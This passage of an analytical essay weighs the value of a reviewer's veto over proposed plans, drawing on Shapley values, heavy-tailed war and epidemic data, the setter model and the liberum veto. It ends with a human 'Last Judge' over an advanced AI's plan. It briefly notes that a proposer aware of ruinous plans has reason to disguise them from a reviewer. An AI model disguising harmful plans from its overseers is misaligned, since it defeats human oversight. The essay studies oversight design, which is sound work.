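By this standard, a reviewer who rejects everything is powerful, because a yes would have let the plan go ahead. But such a reviewer's verdict doesn't depend on the plan. Control over a hazard requires that the outcome depend on the person's choice and that the choice depend on the hazard. Sensitivity in Napel and Widgrén's sense covers the first requirement. The covariance covers both, since a reviewer whose verdicts nobody obeys has no effect on which plans run.

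An unused veto is harder to assess. The political scientist Keith Dowding, whose work Lukes and Haglund criticise, treats power as a disposition that people can hold in reserve. Such a veto may therefore still be very valuable, but we can learn little from its record. In the example, even a perfect reviewer has a 36.8% chance of finding nothing to reject in 1,000 plans. Over 10,000 plans, the chance falls to about 1 in 22,000. If the reviewer has still rejected nothing by then, it is more likely that ruinous plans are rarer than people thought, that the reviewer is missing them, or that proposers hold back plans they expect the reviewer to reject.

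Dowding distinguishes luck from power by asking whether people can respond when someone challenges their interests. An organisation can test a reviewer in the same way by planting a ruinous plan among the real ones. Lukes and Haglund object that a regular match between someone's wishes and what happens is rarely just luck, because the powerful often shape other people's choices without having to act. When assessing vetoes, their objection is a reason to consider what proposers would do if the reviewer left, as well as what the reviewer has done.

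### When either safeguard would have been enough

Suppose two reviewers check every plan, and each would reject every ruinous one. Removing either reviewer alone changes nothing, so each has an outcome difference of zero, although together they save 1,000 units per plan. It is similarly unclear how much difference Stanislav Petrov made in 1983 when he reported a Soviet missile warning as false, since officers above him might have decided not to retaliate even if he had reported it as real.

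Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, discusses several cases of this kind. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, and either would have done so without the other, so by this measure neither made a difference. The measure can also overcount. If Alice and Bob each give $1,000 to a project that needs $2,000 and is worth 15 units, the project fails without either gift. Each of them therefore makes a difference of 15 units, which adds up to 30, twice what the project is worth.

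To fix this, Sempere recommends the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. Each person's share is the amount they add on joining, averaged over every order in which the people involved could have joined. The shares always add up to the total, people who contribute equally get equal shares, and someone who never makes a difference gets nothing. Newton and Leibniz each get half the credit, Alice and Bob get 7.5 units each, and the two reviewers get 500 units each.

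Shapley values are a fair way to divide credit, but they are an unreliable guide to what to do next. If one person can spot ruinous plans but can't stop them, and another can stop them but can't spot them, both are indispensable. Yet each has a Shapley value of 500 units, the same as each of the two redundant reviewers. A manager who wanted to save a salary could safely dismiss one of the redundant reviewers, but dismissing either member of this pair would lose 1,000 units per plan. The outcome difference gives the right answer in both cases, provided the manager recalculates it after each dismissal.

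Commitments that other people have already made matter for the same reason. In Sempere's example, Alice can either fund half of a joint project with Bob or fund a separate project by herself. If Bob has already paid for his half, she should complete the joint project, because the world then gains 15 units instead of 10. Her Shapley value is 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for the separate one, so choosing the higher Shapley value would lead her to the worse option.

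Perfect redundancy is rare. If two reviewers each catch 90% of the ruinous plans independently, together they catch 99%, and removing one lowers the outcome by an average of 90 units per plan. If both miss the same plans, the second reviewer adds nothing, however diligent they are. A second reviewer is therefore more useful if they make different mistakes from the first.

### Stakes and skill

A defender of bit counts can still object that the outcome difference measures the stakes of a position and not the skill of the person who holds it. A night watchman who moves from a furniture warehouse to a nuclear power station becomes far more important without becoming more vigilant. Sempere gives an example of how much of the value can come from the position rather than the person. An organisation has a post worth 100 units and three equally qualified applicants who would otherwise be idle. No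 single applicant makes a difference, since another would take the job. The organisation's Shapley value is 75, and each applicant's is 8.33.

A commenter on *Optimisation Measures* made a related point about difficulty. Someone who wants money could take a menial job, or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays more, its outcome difference is larger, but that doesn't mean the robbery was easier. The reply was that people may want to give credit only for useful achievements, which amounts to conceding that usefulness and difficulty are separate quantities.

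Bit counts don't measure difficulty reliably either. In the debate on *How to measure optimisation power*, one participant compared subtracting x from z with finding values that make a complicated logical formula come out true or false as required. In suitably chosen cases, a random guess is equally likely to succeed at both tasks, so both score the same number of bits, even though the second can be too hard for very powerful computers. A bit count measures how unlikely a result would be without the person's effort, which is only loosely related to how hard it was to achieve.

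The stronger part of the defence is that counting bits doesn't require people to agree on how much worse one outcome is than another. If control is measured by differences in value, and one person thinks a ruined river is 1,000 times as bad as a failed product while another thinks it is 10 times as bad, they will disagree about how much control a reviewer has, even if they agree on every fact about what the reviewer did. The arbitrary zero and unit of the value scale matter little, because ratios of differences in utility don't depend on them, as *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out. The veto's 1,000 units are about 2,000 times the half unit gained by the long search, and that ratio stays the same on any permissible scale.

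Researchers on voting power have had the same dispute. Braham and Holler argued that a measure of influence should ignore preferences. Napel and Widgrén (2005), in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, replied that preferences belong in the analysis because they help to determine what actually happens. Their earlier work suggests, reasonably, that the choice depends on the measure's purpose. Someone designing a constitution should ignore members' current preferences, because these will change, but someone estimating a country's influence over the next few years should include them.

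Mutual information, the number of bits that the verdict reveals about whether a plan is ruinous, comes close to measuring a reviewer's skill. It is 0.0114 bits per plan for a perfect reviewer, and zero for one who tosses a coin or rejects everything. But it is also 0.0114 bits for a reviewer who accepts only the ruinous plans, since those verdicts are just as informative. The miss rate and the rate of false rejections describe skill better, because they count accepted ruinous plans and rejected safe plans separately.

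The outcome difference is enough on its own to decide whether to keep a veto, as long as the baseline is what would really happen without it. It is also enough to choose between two candidates for the same post, because the stakes are the same for both. Comparing reviewers in different posts requires separate measures of skill and stakes, because neither can be worked out from the other. A reviewer who misses 1% of ruinous plans and makes no other mistakes saves an average of 990 units per plan reviewed if each ruinous plan loses 1,000,000 units, but about 0.01 units if each loses 10. With the larger loss, switching the system off would be better than keeping the reviewer by 9.5 units per plan.

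## Rare, extreme and irreversible harms

The example of the thousand plans assumes premise 3. One plan in 1,000 accounts for all of the expected loss, and that loss is a million times the largest gain. Wars and epidemics have long records, so they are some of the best evidence on whether real losses follow this pattern. Permanence matters as well as size, because a proposal that does good on average can still be worth rejecting if nobody can undo it.

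### How much of the loss the worst cases carry

The simplest model of heavy-tailed harm is the Pareto distribution. If every harm is at least m in size, the probability that a harm exceeds x is

P(X > x) = (m/x)^a

for any x above m. The smaller a is, the more common very large harms are. When a is above 1, the average harm is m × a/(a − 1), and a short calculation gives the share of the expected loss that comes from the worst fraction p of cases.

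1. The worst fraction p of cases lie above the threshold t = m × p^(−1/a).
2. The part of a Pareto distribution above any threshold is another Pareto distribution with the same a, so these cases have an average size of t × a/(a − 1).
3. They contribute p × t × a/(a − 1) to the expected loss. Dividing by the overall average leaves p × t/m, which equals p^(1 − 1/a).

| Distribution of harm | Share from worst 10% | Share from worst 1% | Share from worst 0.1% |
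|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, a = 1.1 | 81% | 66% | 53% |
| Pareto, a = 1.5 | 46% | 22% | 10% |
| Pareto, a = 2 | 32% | 10% | 3% |
| Pareto, a = 3 | 22% | 5% | 1% |
| Exponential (light tail) | 33% | 6% | 0.8% |

A tail heavier than an exponential one doesn't guarantee that rare cases dominate the total loss. With a = 3, the worst 1% of cases account for slightly less of the loss than they would under an exponential distribution. Premise 3 holds only if a is close to 1 or below it.

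If a is 1 or less, the average is infinite and the formula fails. Real harms have some upper limit, such as the death of everyone alive, which makes the average finite. Suppose a is 0.5 and no harm can be more than a million times the smallest. The average harm is then 1,000 times the smallest, and the worst 1% of harms account for 91% of the expected loss. Raising the limit a hundredfold raises the average tenfold, even if no harm near either limit has ever happened.

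### Wars and epidemics

For interstate wars, a appears to be well below 1. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) examined 95 wars that began between 1823 and 2003, and estimated a at 0.53 for the 51 with at least 7,061 battle deaths. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) report that the median war in these records caused 7,900 battle deaths. The Second World War caused 16.6 million, about 2,100 times as many.

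A longer record gives a similar result. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) estimated the tail exponent a at about 0.67 for 565 armed conflicts over 2,000 years. They capped possible casualties at the world's population, then 7.2 billion, and concluded that the recorded average was much too low. Scaled to that population, conflicts with more than 145,000 casualties averaged 17.7 million in the record but 36.9 million by their estimate, because the fitted curve allows for wars worse than any so far. Raising the cap to 9 billion changed the estimate by less than a tenth.

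Clauset and his co-authors trace the largest wars to escalation. In their data, a conflict's yearly deaths were about as likely to grow tenfold or a hundredfold as to shrink by the same factor. Civil wars tended to calm down once they became very large, but interstate wars remained at risk of escalating further. Someone who approves a war is therefore accepting a very wide range of possible sizes, and a war that later kills millions may look ordinary when it begins.

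The shape of the tail is less certain for epidemics. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied 72 epidemics since 429 BC, each with more than 1,000 deaths. The median was 76,000 deaths and the average 4.9 million, and they estimated a at about 0.62. Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed the same data and found that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, fits equally well. Such a distribution has a finite average even without a cap. The record is also patchy, and the Black Death is the only epidemic it includes between 735 and 1485.

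This dispute matters little to premise 3. Even with Corral's log-normal curve cut off at 7.7 billion deaths, the worst 1% of epidemics account for about 74% of expected deaths.

Severe but infrequent epidemics also cause most of the deaths in a set of simulated respiratory epidemics described by the Center for Global Development. In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues estimate that respiratory pandemics will kill an average of 2.5 million people a year, although most years would have far fewer deaths. They also report that epidemics are becoming more frequent. Bell, von Agris and colleagues (2025) dispute such claims in *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks*, arguing that better detection explains part of the apparent rise. They note that the largest Ebola outbreak killed fewer than 12,000 people, about as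 many as tuberculosis kills in four days. If they are right, large epidemics are less frequent than the simulations imply, but the worst few could still cause most of the deaths.

Premise 3 therefore looks sound for wars and epidemics, but not for harm in general. Cirillo and Taleb contrast epidemics with car accidents and falls from ladders, where no single event can add much to the total. A reviewer who approves ladder designs will never prevent a loss that outweighs all the others. The records of wars and epidemics describe harms that had grown large enough for historians to notice, so they can't be used to estimate how many proposals could lead to such a harm.

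### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

Irreversible harm need not be large. The extinction of an obscure snail is permanent, while a stock market crash can cost trillions and be over in a few years. Permanence adds a reason for caution that is independent of heavy tails. Arrow and Fisher identified this reason in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), as did the economist Claude Henry in work published the same year.

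Suppose a dam would permanently flood a valley. It would gain 1 unit in the first period. In the second, it would be equally likely to gain 20 units or, if the valley turns out to have held something valuable, to lose 16. By then, people will know which is true.

- Building now has an expected value of 1 + (20 − 16)/2 = 3 units.
- Waiting and then building regardless has an expected value of 2 units.
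- Waiting and then building only if the news is good has an expected value of 20/2 = 10 units.

Building at once is worth 3 and waiting for the news is worth 10, so it is better to wait. But someone who forgets that the news is coming values waiting at only 2, and builds at once. Economists call the difference between 10 and 2 the quasi-option value, which is what the information is worth to someone who has kept the choice open.

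If people could remove the dam for free, building now would be better than waiting. They could collect the first unit and remove the dam if the news was bad, for an expected value of 11 units. Irreversibility is in this sense a matter of degree, set by the cost of removal. If removal costs c units, up to 16, building now is worth 11 − c/2, so waiting is better once removal costs more than 2 units.

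A veto can preserve the option of carrying out a plan later if the proposer can submit it again. The reviewer then has a good reason to reject a plan even when its expected value is positive. Comparing the plan with a permanent refusal would miss this reason.

Waiting is useful only if it brings information. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that the original result assumes people learn about the consequences whether or not they build. If people could learn what the valley was worth only by building the dam, waiting would be worth 2 units and building 3. New medicines are often in this position, since nobody learns how a drug affects patients by withholding it. A small trial can provide the information while putting few people at risk.

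### Ruin over many decisions

A risk that is acceptable once may be unacceptable as a habit. If each decision has a probability q of ruin, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one ruin in n decisions is

1 − (1 − q)^n

A committee might reasonably accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster for a worthwhile project. After 10,000 such projects, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. To keep the chance below 1% over 1,000 projects, the risk from each must be below about 1 in 100,000. Risk from natural hazards builds up in the same way. Madhav and colleagues estimate that an epidemic as deadly as COVID-19 has a 2–3% chance of starting in any year, which comes to a 64–78% chance of at least one over 50 years.

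In the sums so far, ruin is a loss of fixed size, and plans keep coming after it. If ruin ends the enterprise, it also removes every later gain. In the example, an average of 999 harmless plans come before the first ruinous one, at half a unit each, so the expected total gain before ruin is only 499.5 units, however long people hoped to run the system. A reviewer who stops 99% of ruinous plans and makes no other mistakes raises that total to about 50,000 units. Without the reviewer, doubling the gain from each harmless plan, which is the most that any search among them could do, would raise the total only to 999 units.

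Premise 3 can therefore be true even if the immediate loss is not enormous, as long as the ruin is permanent and the future would otherwise have been long and reasonably good.

The calculation assumes that each plan carries a fresh risk. If the danger is one hidden flaw that will either ruin the first plan or never cause trouble, the risk doesn't build up, and surviving the first plan removes it.

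### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman's dismal theorem is a limiting case of the argument from extreme harm. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) asked how much people today should pay to be sure of one more unit of consumption in an uncertain future. The theorem states that, under certain conditions, the amount is infinite.

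Economists usually assume that an extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. A common formula sets its value at c^(−η), where c is future consumption as a fraction of today's and η measures how quickly the value rises as consumption falls. With η = 2, an extra unit is worth 10,000 times as much as today if consumption falls to 1% of its present level, and 100 million times as much if it falls to 0.01%. The amount worth giving up today for one extra unit in the future is the average of its value across all possible futures, weighted by probability, before any discount for delay.

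The average is finite if the poorest futures are improbable enough. Weitzman pointed out that people have to estimate how variable the future is from limited data, and that uncertainty about the variability fattens the tail. If the logarithm of c follows a bell curve of unknown width, a forecaster who allows for that uncertainty gets, under standard assumptions, a distribution whose tails follow a power law. A fall to 0.01% might then be an eighth as likely as a fall to 1%, while the extra unit is worth 10,000 times as much. Each step towards zero consumption adds more to the average than the step before, so the average is infinite.

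The economist William Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that Weitzman had made an important point about the choice of probability distributions, but found that the theorem holds only under limited conditions that many uncertain situations don't meet. A floor under consumption removes the infinity. If consumption could never fall below 1% of today's, the extra unit could never be worth more than 10,000 times its present value. But the answer then depends heavily on where one puts the floor, and there is little evidence to guide that choice. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he cared far more about the simple ideas behind his approach than about its technicalities.

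Vetoes are easier to defend when losses are very large but finite than when the expected loss is infinite. If the expected loss without a veto is infinite, a reviewer who lets through 1% of disasters at random still leaves an infinite expected loss. The outcome difference is then infinity minus infinity, which is undefined, so the measure can't distinguish this reviewer from one who lets through half. The bound on the loss a veto can prevent also fails when the average squared loss is infinite.

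### Tiny probabilities of enormous harm

Large finite losses cause trouble too. A one in a billion chance of losing two billion units has an expected loss of 2 units, which is more than the largest gain from any harmless plan in the example. A reviewer who took every such possibility seriously would reject every plan. Philosophers call it fanaticism when a large enough prize or loss, however improbable, outweighs any ordinary consideration.

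Yudkowsky gave the problem its best-known form in 2007 and called it Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people. The threat is almost certainly empty, but for any fixed probability that it is real, the stranger can name a number of deaths large enough that the expected harm outweighs the five dollars.

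One response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the day. But risks accumulate. A reviewer who ignored every risk below that level could approve 20,000 plans, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of disaster, and face a 63% chance of at least one disaster. Applying the threshold to the whole series of decisions would help, but someone would then have to decide where the series begins and ends.

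Another response is to put a limit on how bad an outcome can be. The stranger then gains nothing by naming larger numbers. But with this limit, additional harm counts for almost nothing once an outcome is bad enough, so killing a trillion people might count as hardly worse than killing a billion.

The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that rejecting fanaticism altogether is harder than it looks. Most people would exchange a certain benefit for a vastly larger one that is very slightly less likely. Repeating such exchanges often enough leaves them with a tiny chance of an astronomical benefit. Anyone who objects to that result must either reject one of the exchanges, however much larger the new benefit is, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

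The economist Robin Hanson's reply to the mugger seems the most useful for a reviewer. Very few people can ever decide the fate of a vast number of others, so the mugger's claim becomes less believable as the number grows. If the probability falls at least as fast as the threatened harm grows, larger threats don't have larger expected harm.

Whether larger harms deserve more attention depends partly on the tail of the distribution. In a Pareto distribution with tail exponent a, the expected loss from harms between x and 2x in size is proportional to x^(1 − a), so it shrinks with x if a is above 1 and grows if a is below 1. Estimates for wars and epidemics put a below 1, which means larger events deserve more attention up to the point where the cap takes effect. Their probabilities aren't tiny, so a reviewer can take them seriously without accepting the reasoning in Pascal's mugging. In Clauset's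 model, the chance of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War in the next 100 years is about 43%.

### When the rejection does the harm

A proposer can appeal to extreme harm to argue for acceptance as easily as a reviewer can to argue for rejection. Rejecting a vaccine, a flood barrier or a defence against attack, for example, may have irreversible consequences. The OECD observes that both the costs and the benefits of a policy may be irreversible.

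In the dam example, suppose there is a 1% chance of a flood in the first period that would destroy a town downstream, a loss of 1,000 units, and that the dam would prevent it. The expected loss from waiting is 10 units, which reduces the value of waiting from 10 to 0, while building now is still worth 3. Waiting now also risks an irreversible loss, because the town, like the valley, is irreplaceable.

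Delay can do serious harm even when no single refusal looks dramatic. If a programme would prevent a tenth of the deaths that Madhav and colleagues expect from respiratory pandemics, a reviewer who holds it up for one year causes an average of 250,000 deaths. Most years would show no sign of this harm because they have no severe pandemic.

The possibility of harmful rejections weakens the case for blanket caution but strengthens the case for a reviewer with good judgement. Suppose one plan in 1,000 still loses 1,000,000 units, another one in 1,000 prevents a loss of the same size, and the rest gain half a unit on average. Running everything is now worth about half a unit per plan, and switching the system off is worth 0. A perfect reviewer is worth 1,000 units per plan more than running everything and slightly over 1,000 more than switching off. Without the plans that prevent large losses,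 the reviewer's advantage over switching off was only half a unit. However, a false rejection can now do as much harm as a missed disaster, so rejecting a plan is no longer a safe default.

### What a clean record proves

People often judge a risky system by its record. After n runs without a disaster, the probability q of disaster on each run could still be as high as about 3/n. The chance of n clean runs is (1 − q)^n, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A higher q would have produced at least one disaster more than 95% of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons for any n above 30.

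After 1,000 clean plans, the upper bound on the rate of ruinous plans is 3 in 1,000, three times the actual rate in the example. At 1,000,000 units per disaster, the expected loss could be as high as 3,000 units per plan. The system is worth running without a reviewer only if fewer than about one plan in two million is ruinous, and showing this with 95% confidence would take about six million clean plans. By the same rule, to show that a reviewer's miss rate is below 1 in 2,000, an organisation would need to plant about 6,000 ruinous plans and see the reviewer catch them all.

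An upper bound is a poor substitute for a best estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several bounds compounds their pessimism. If none of ten kinds of disaster has occurred in 1,000 runs, adding their individual upper bounds of 3 in 1,000 gives 30 in 1,000, although the same runs show that the total risk is probably below 3 in 1,000.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for starting from what people already know about the hazard and then updating on the record. Assuming ignorance instead doesn't settle the estimate, because there is more than one way to express ignorance. After 1,000 clean plans, treating every rate as equally likely beforehand gives an estimated loss of 998 units per plan, while another standard starting point, the Jeffreys prior, gives about 500.

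The decades since 1945 show how hard such records are to interpret. Ten wars with at least 26,625 battle deaths began between 1914 and 1939, but only five between 1940 and 2003. This "long peace" could have occurred even if the risk of war never changed, though many people have seen it as proof that the world has become safer. Clauset simulated histories with a constant risk of war, and about 62% of them contained a 64-year stretch at least as peaceful. He estimated that the post-war pattern would have to last about another 100 years to be convincing evidence of a change. Cirillo and Taleb make a similar point about conflicts with more than 5 million casualties. These were 93 years apart on average, so sixty years without one is weak evidence that they have become less likely.

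Others find a change in the same kind of data. *Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) looked at the full range of war sizes instead of only the extreme tail, and identified 1950 as the most likely date of a change for the better. *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2020) found several changes, including some on either side of the World Wars and another in the late twentieth century. Smaller wars are much more common than world wars, so a shift in their size can be detected decades sooner. Such a shift is evidence about the largest wars only to the extent that large and small wars have the same causes.

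## The power to reject and the power to propose

The plans in the example come from a fixed mix, whoever reviews them. Real proposers choose what to put forward, usually with some idea of what the reviewer will accept. They have agenda power, the power to decide which proposals come up, in what form and in what order. A reviewer with only a veto may find that every plan on offer is just good enough to accept. The veto may still have changed those plans a great deal without being used, because the proposers anticipated it.

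### Preventing action and initiating it

In *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968, published as a book chapter in 1971), the sociologist James Coleman distinguished two powers that a member of a voting body can have. Both are calculated by counting every possible pattern of yes and no votes once. The power to prevent action is the share of successful patterns that would fail if the member switched from yes to no. The power to initiate action is the share of failing patterns that would succeed if the member switched from no to yes. In *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices to Inform the Choice of Voting*, Leech (2002) notes that the two are equal under simple majority rule but differ under other rules.

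A committee might have a chair and two other members, and act only if the chair and at least one other member vote yes. Three of the eight possible voting patterns lead to action, and the chair could block all three by switching to no, so the chair's power to prevent action is 1. The chair could turn three of the five failing patterns into action by switching to yes, so the chair's power to initiate action is 3/5. Each of the other members has a power to prevent of 1/3 and a power to initiate of 1/5.

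Suppose the committee gives everyone a veto. Each member's power to prevent action is now 1. But only one pattern in eight leads to action, and each member's power to initiate it is 1/7. The chair can still block any action but has lost most of the power to initiate it. Coleman found that the United Nations Security Council, where five permanent members have vetoes, was nearly immobilised from the start. Under its original rules, 57 of 2,048 patterns led to action, or 2.8%. Enlarging the Council from 11 members to 15 lowered the figure to 2.6%.

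Initiating action, in Coleman's sense, means supplying the missing vote for a proposal that someone has already written, so the power to initiate is different from agenda power. If a proposer and a reviewer must both agree, they form a committee of two in which each has a veto. Each scores 1 for preventing action and 1/3 for initiating it, even though the proposer writes every plan and the reviewer only accepts or rejects it.

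### A take-it-or-leave-it offer

The standard model of agenda power comes from *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978). It describes local services such as schools, where officials propose a budget and residents vote on it. The officials want as much money as the residents will approve. If the residents vote no, spending goes to a default that the law sets in advance, such as zero or last year's figure.

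A simple version has one proposer and one veto holder, who each want the outcome as close as possible to their own ideal point on a line. The default is 0, the veto holder's ideal is 3 and the proposer's is 10.

1. The default is 3 units from the veto holder's ideal, so the veto holder will accept anything from 0 to 6.
2. The proposer wants to get as close to 10 as possible, and offers 6.
3. The veto holder accepts. An outcome of 6 is also 3 units from the ideal, and Romer and Rosenthal assume that people vote yes when they are indifferent. (An offer just below 6 would break the tie.)

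The veto holder ends up no better off than under the default, while the proposer is 6 units better off. If the two swapped roles, the new proposer would offer 3, and the other would accept because 3 is closer to 10 than 0 is.

| Default | Outcome | Veto holder's distance from ideal under the default | Distance under the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| −4 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| 0 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
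| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

A veto guarantees its holder the default but nothing better. With a default of −6, the veto holder gains 2 units, but only because the proposer has already reached 10 and has no reason to ask for more. The veto's value therefore depends on how good the default is for its holder, and anyone who can make the default worse can get more out of the holder without changing the veto.

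The size of the outcome difference again depends on the baseline. A proposer free to act alone would choose 10, so the veto brings the outcome 4 units closer to the veto holder's ideal. Compared with staying at the default, the veto holder gains nothing. The human in the off-switch game did better because the robot's objective matched the human's. A proposer that has its own aims and knows exactly what the veto holder will accept can keep the whole gain from agreement.

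Romer and Rosenthal concluded that most voters may be better off if officials can raise some tax without asking them, a result they called seemingly perverse. Suppose the proposer in the example may spend 2 units without approval. The default rises to 2, the most that the veto holder will accept falls to 4, and the outcome is 1 unit from the veto holder's ideal instead of 3. Giving up part of the veto helps the veto holder because refusing a proposal no longer means no spending at all.

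Oregon later changed its default in much this way. Before 1987, if voters rejected a school district's budget, its spending often fell back to zero or a very low level. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's spending in cash terms. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that the guarantee sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the default.

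A bad default can also make people accept a risk of ruin. If rejecting a plan in the thousand-plan example meant a loss of 2,000 units instead of nothing, a reviewer who knew only the odds would do better to accept every plan, at an expected loss of about 1,000 units each. An organisation leaves its reviewer with such a default when it dismisses the staff who could do the work without the machine.

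Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, acknowledges that the model imposes a very restrictive structure on the political process. The proposer makes only one offer and knows the voters' preferences exactly. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, prove that in many legislative settings a proposer who can keep making offers gets her favourite outcome whatever the initial default. But the reviewer can benefit when the proposer doesn't know what the reviewer will accept.

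### Vetoes that nobody uses

The veto holder in the example approves every proposal, so the verdicts have zero entropy. Yet without the veto, the outcome would have been 10 instead of 6. The KL divergence between those two outcomes is infinite, because 6 had no chance of happening without the veto. An unused veto can therefore count as zero bits or infinitely many, depending on whether one measures the verdicts or the veto's effect on proposals. A record of verdicts is enough to calculate only the first.

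Rejections happen in this model when the proposer is unsure what the veto holder will accept. Suppose the proposer thinks the veto holder's ideal is equally likely to be 3, which makes 6 the highest acceptable offer, or 2, which makes 4 the highest. An offer of 4 is certain to pass. An offer of 6 passes half the time and otherwise leaves the outcome at 0, for an average of 3. The proposer therefore offers 4, and a veto holder whose ideal is 3 ends up 1 unit from it, instead of the 3 units it would be if the proposer knew that ideal. If the proposer thought an ideal of 3 was more than two-thirds likely, it would offer 6, and a veto holder whose ideal was 2 would reject the offer.

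American presidents provide the best-studied case. They can veto bills, and Congress can override them only with two-thirds majorities in both chambers. *Veto Bargaining*, by the political scientist Charles Cameron, uses game theory and new data to study how presidents extract concessions from a Congress that the other party controls. His later essay, *The Presidential Veto*, reports that presidents vetoed only about 2% of all enactments between 1945 and 1992, though the rate was as high as 20% for very important bills under divided party control. A rejection rate of 2% has an entropy of 0.14 bits per bill.

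Veto threats show more of the veto's effect than vetoes do. Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann (2000), in *Testing Formal Theories of Political Rhetoric*, traced the history of 443 bills from the same period. Presidents threatened to veto 106 of them. Congress made no concessions on 33 of these, made some on 63, and gave in completely on 10. Presidents vetoed all 33 bills on which Congress conceded nothing, and signed 37 of the other 73. The sample included all the vetoed bills that met the study's criteria but only a fraction of the signed ones, so these raw counts make threats look less effective than they were. The paper's weighted figures imply that Congress conceded at least partly on about nine in ten threatened bills.

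Some of those threats were probably bluffs. In the model that fitted the data better, a president who would accept the original bill can still gain from threatening a veto, because presidents who would veto it make the same threat. The study also leaves out bills that Congress never passed, so it misses any that a threat stopped from passing.

The veto's effect is harder to measure when the president neither uses it nor threatens to. Cameron suspects that this silent influence on legislation may be more important than open bargaining. But every American president has had the veto, so there are no presidents without it for comparison. Comparing periods of united and divided party control doesn't solve the problem, since the president's legislative programme changes too. Silence can also mean agreement or inattention. The same ambiguity arises in naval command by veto, where subordinates act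 unless their commander objects.

Anticipation can prevent a catastrophe only if the proposer can recognise one. In the example of the thousand plans, a proposer that could spot the ruinous plans and had something to lose from a rejection would hold them back. The veto would then save 1,000 units per plan without any rejections. A proposer that doesn't know which plans are ruinous will submit them, and the reviewer has to catch them. A proposer that knows but wants them accepted has a reason to disguise them.

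### When anyone can say no

The Sejm, the parliament of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, shows the harm a veto can do when it is too easy to use. Under the *liberum veto*, any deputy could block a measure, and the objection could also end the session and cancel everything it had already passed. In 1652 one deputy ended a session without result by objecting to its extension. Others followed his example, and during the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, which ended in 1763, only one Sejm passed any laws. Reformers abolished the liberum veto in the constitution of 1791. Within four years Russia, Prussia and Austria had taken the last of the Commonwealth's territory.

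The rule protected the nobility against the king and forced a majority to negotiate with deputies it might otherwise have ignored. For this to work, objections have to be rare. If each of 200 deputies has even a 1% independent chance of objecting to a bill, 87% of bills fail.

Foreign powers that wanted the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth to stay weak only had to bribe one deputy to use his veto. Someone who wants change can use a veto only to block proposals, but for someone who prefers the default, a veto is as good as the power to set the agenda. In the setter model, a veto holder whose ideal outcome is the default, 0, gets 0 whatever the proposer offers.

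The liberum veto also applied to many bills at once, so a deputy with a sound objection to one could destroy a dozen good ones. Confining each veto to the bill in question would have prevented this, and allowing overrides would have weakened the lone objector. Congress tried to override about half of the regular presidential vetoes between 1945 and 1992, according to Cameron, and succeeded in about 45% of those attempts.

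An override is less attractive when the lone objector may be the only person who has noticed a coming disaster. Several controllers can each hold a rocket launch because a delay usually does far less harm than an explosion. Rejection did much more harm in the Sejm, since a country that couldn't pass laws couldn't raise taxes for its army either. Giving many people a veto makes sense if a rejection does little harm and a missed disaster would do a lot, but it makes much less sense if repeated rejections can themselves add up to a disaster.

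### One verdict on a finished plan

The other extreme is a veto that one person uses once. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed a goal for an AI far more capable than people. In Yudkowsky's later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI would do what existing people would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast, and understood and controlled themselves better. It would act to the extent that most people's wishes, worked out this way, agreed. The 2004 proposal includes a "Last Judge", who would look at the finished plan and answer yes or no.

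The judge's verdict carries at most 1 bit, although the plan might determine the whole future. This limit is useful because a judge who could amend the plan, or keep sending it back, would gradually replace humanity's wishes with their own.

A single verdict can still prevent an enormous loss if the judge recognises it. Recognising it is difficult here because the plan is meant to draw on knowledge and self-understanding that the judge lacks. An eighteenth-century slaveholder acting as Last Judge might have rejected a future without slavery. A judge who tried to avoid this mistake by assuming that the plan was always wiser would approve anything. The check is most useful against failures so extreme that no improvement in human values could explain them, such as a plan in which everybody dies.

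The default matters as much as it does for a school budget. If a rejection means that the AI stays off and its designers try again, the judge can be strict. If a less careful group is about to switch on an AI of its own, the judge may have to accept a plan with serious faults. If the judge only says no, the designers also learn very little about what went wrong.

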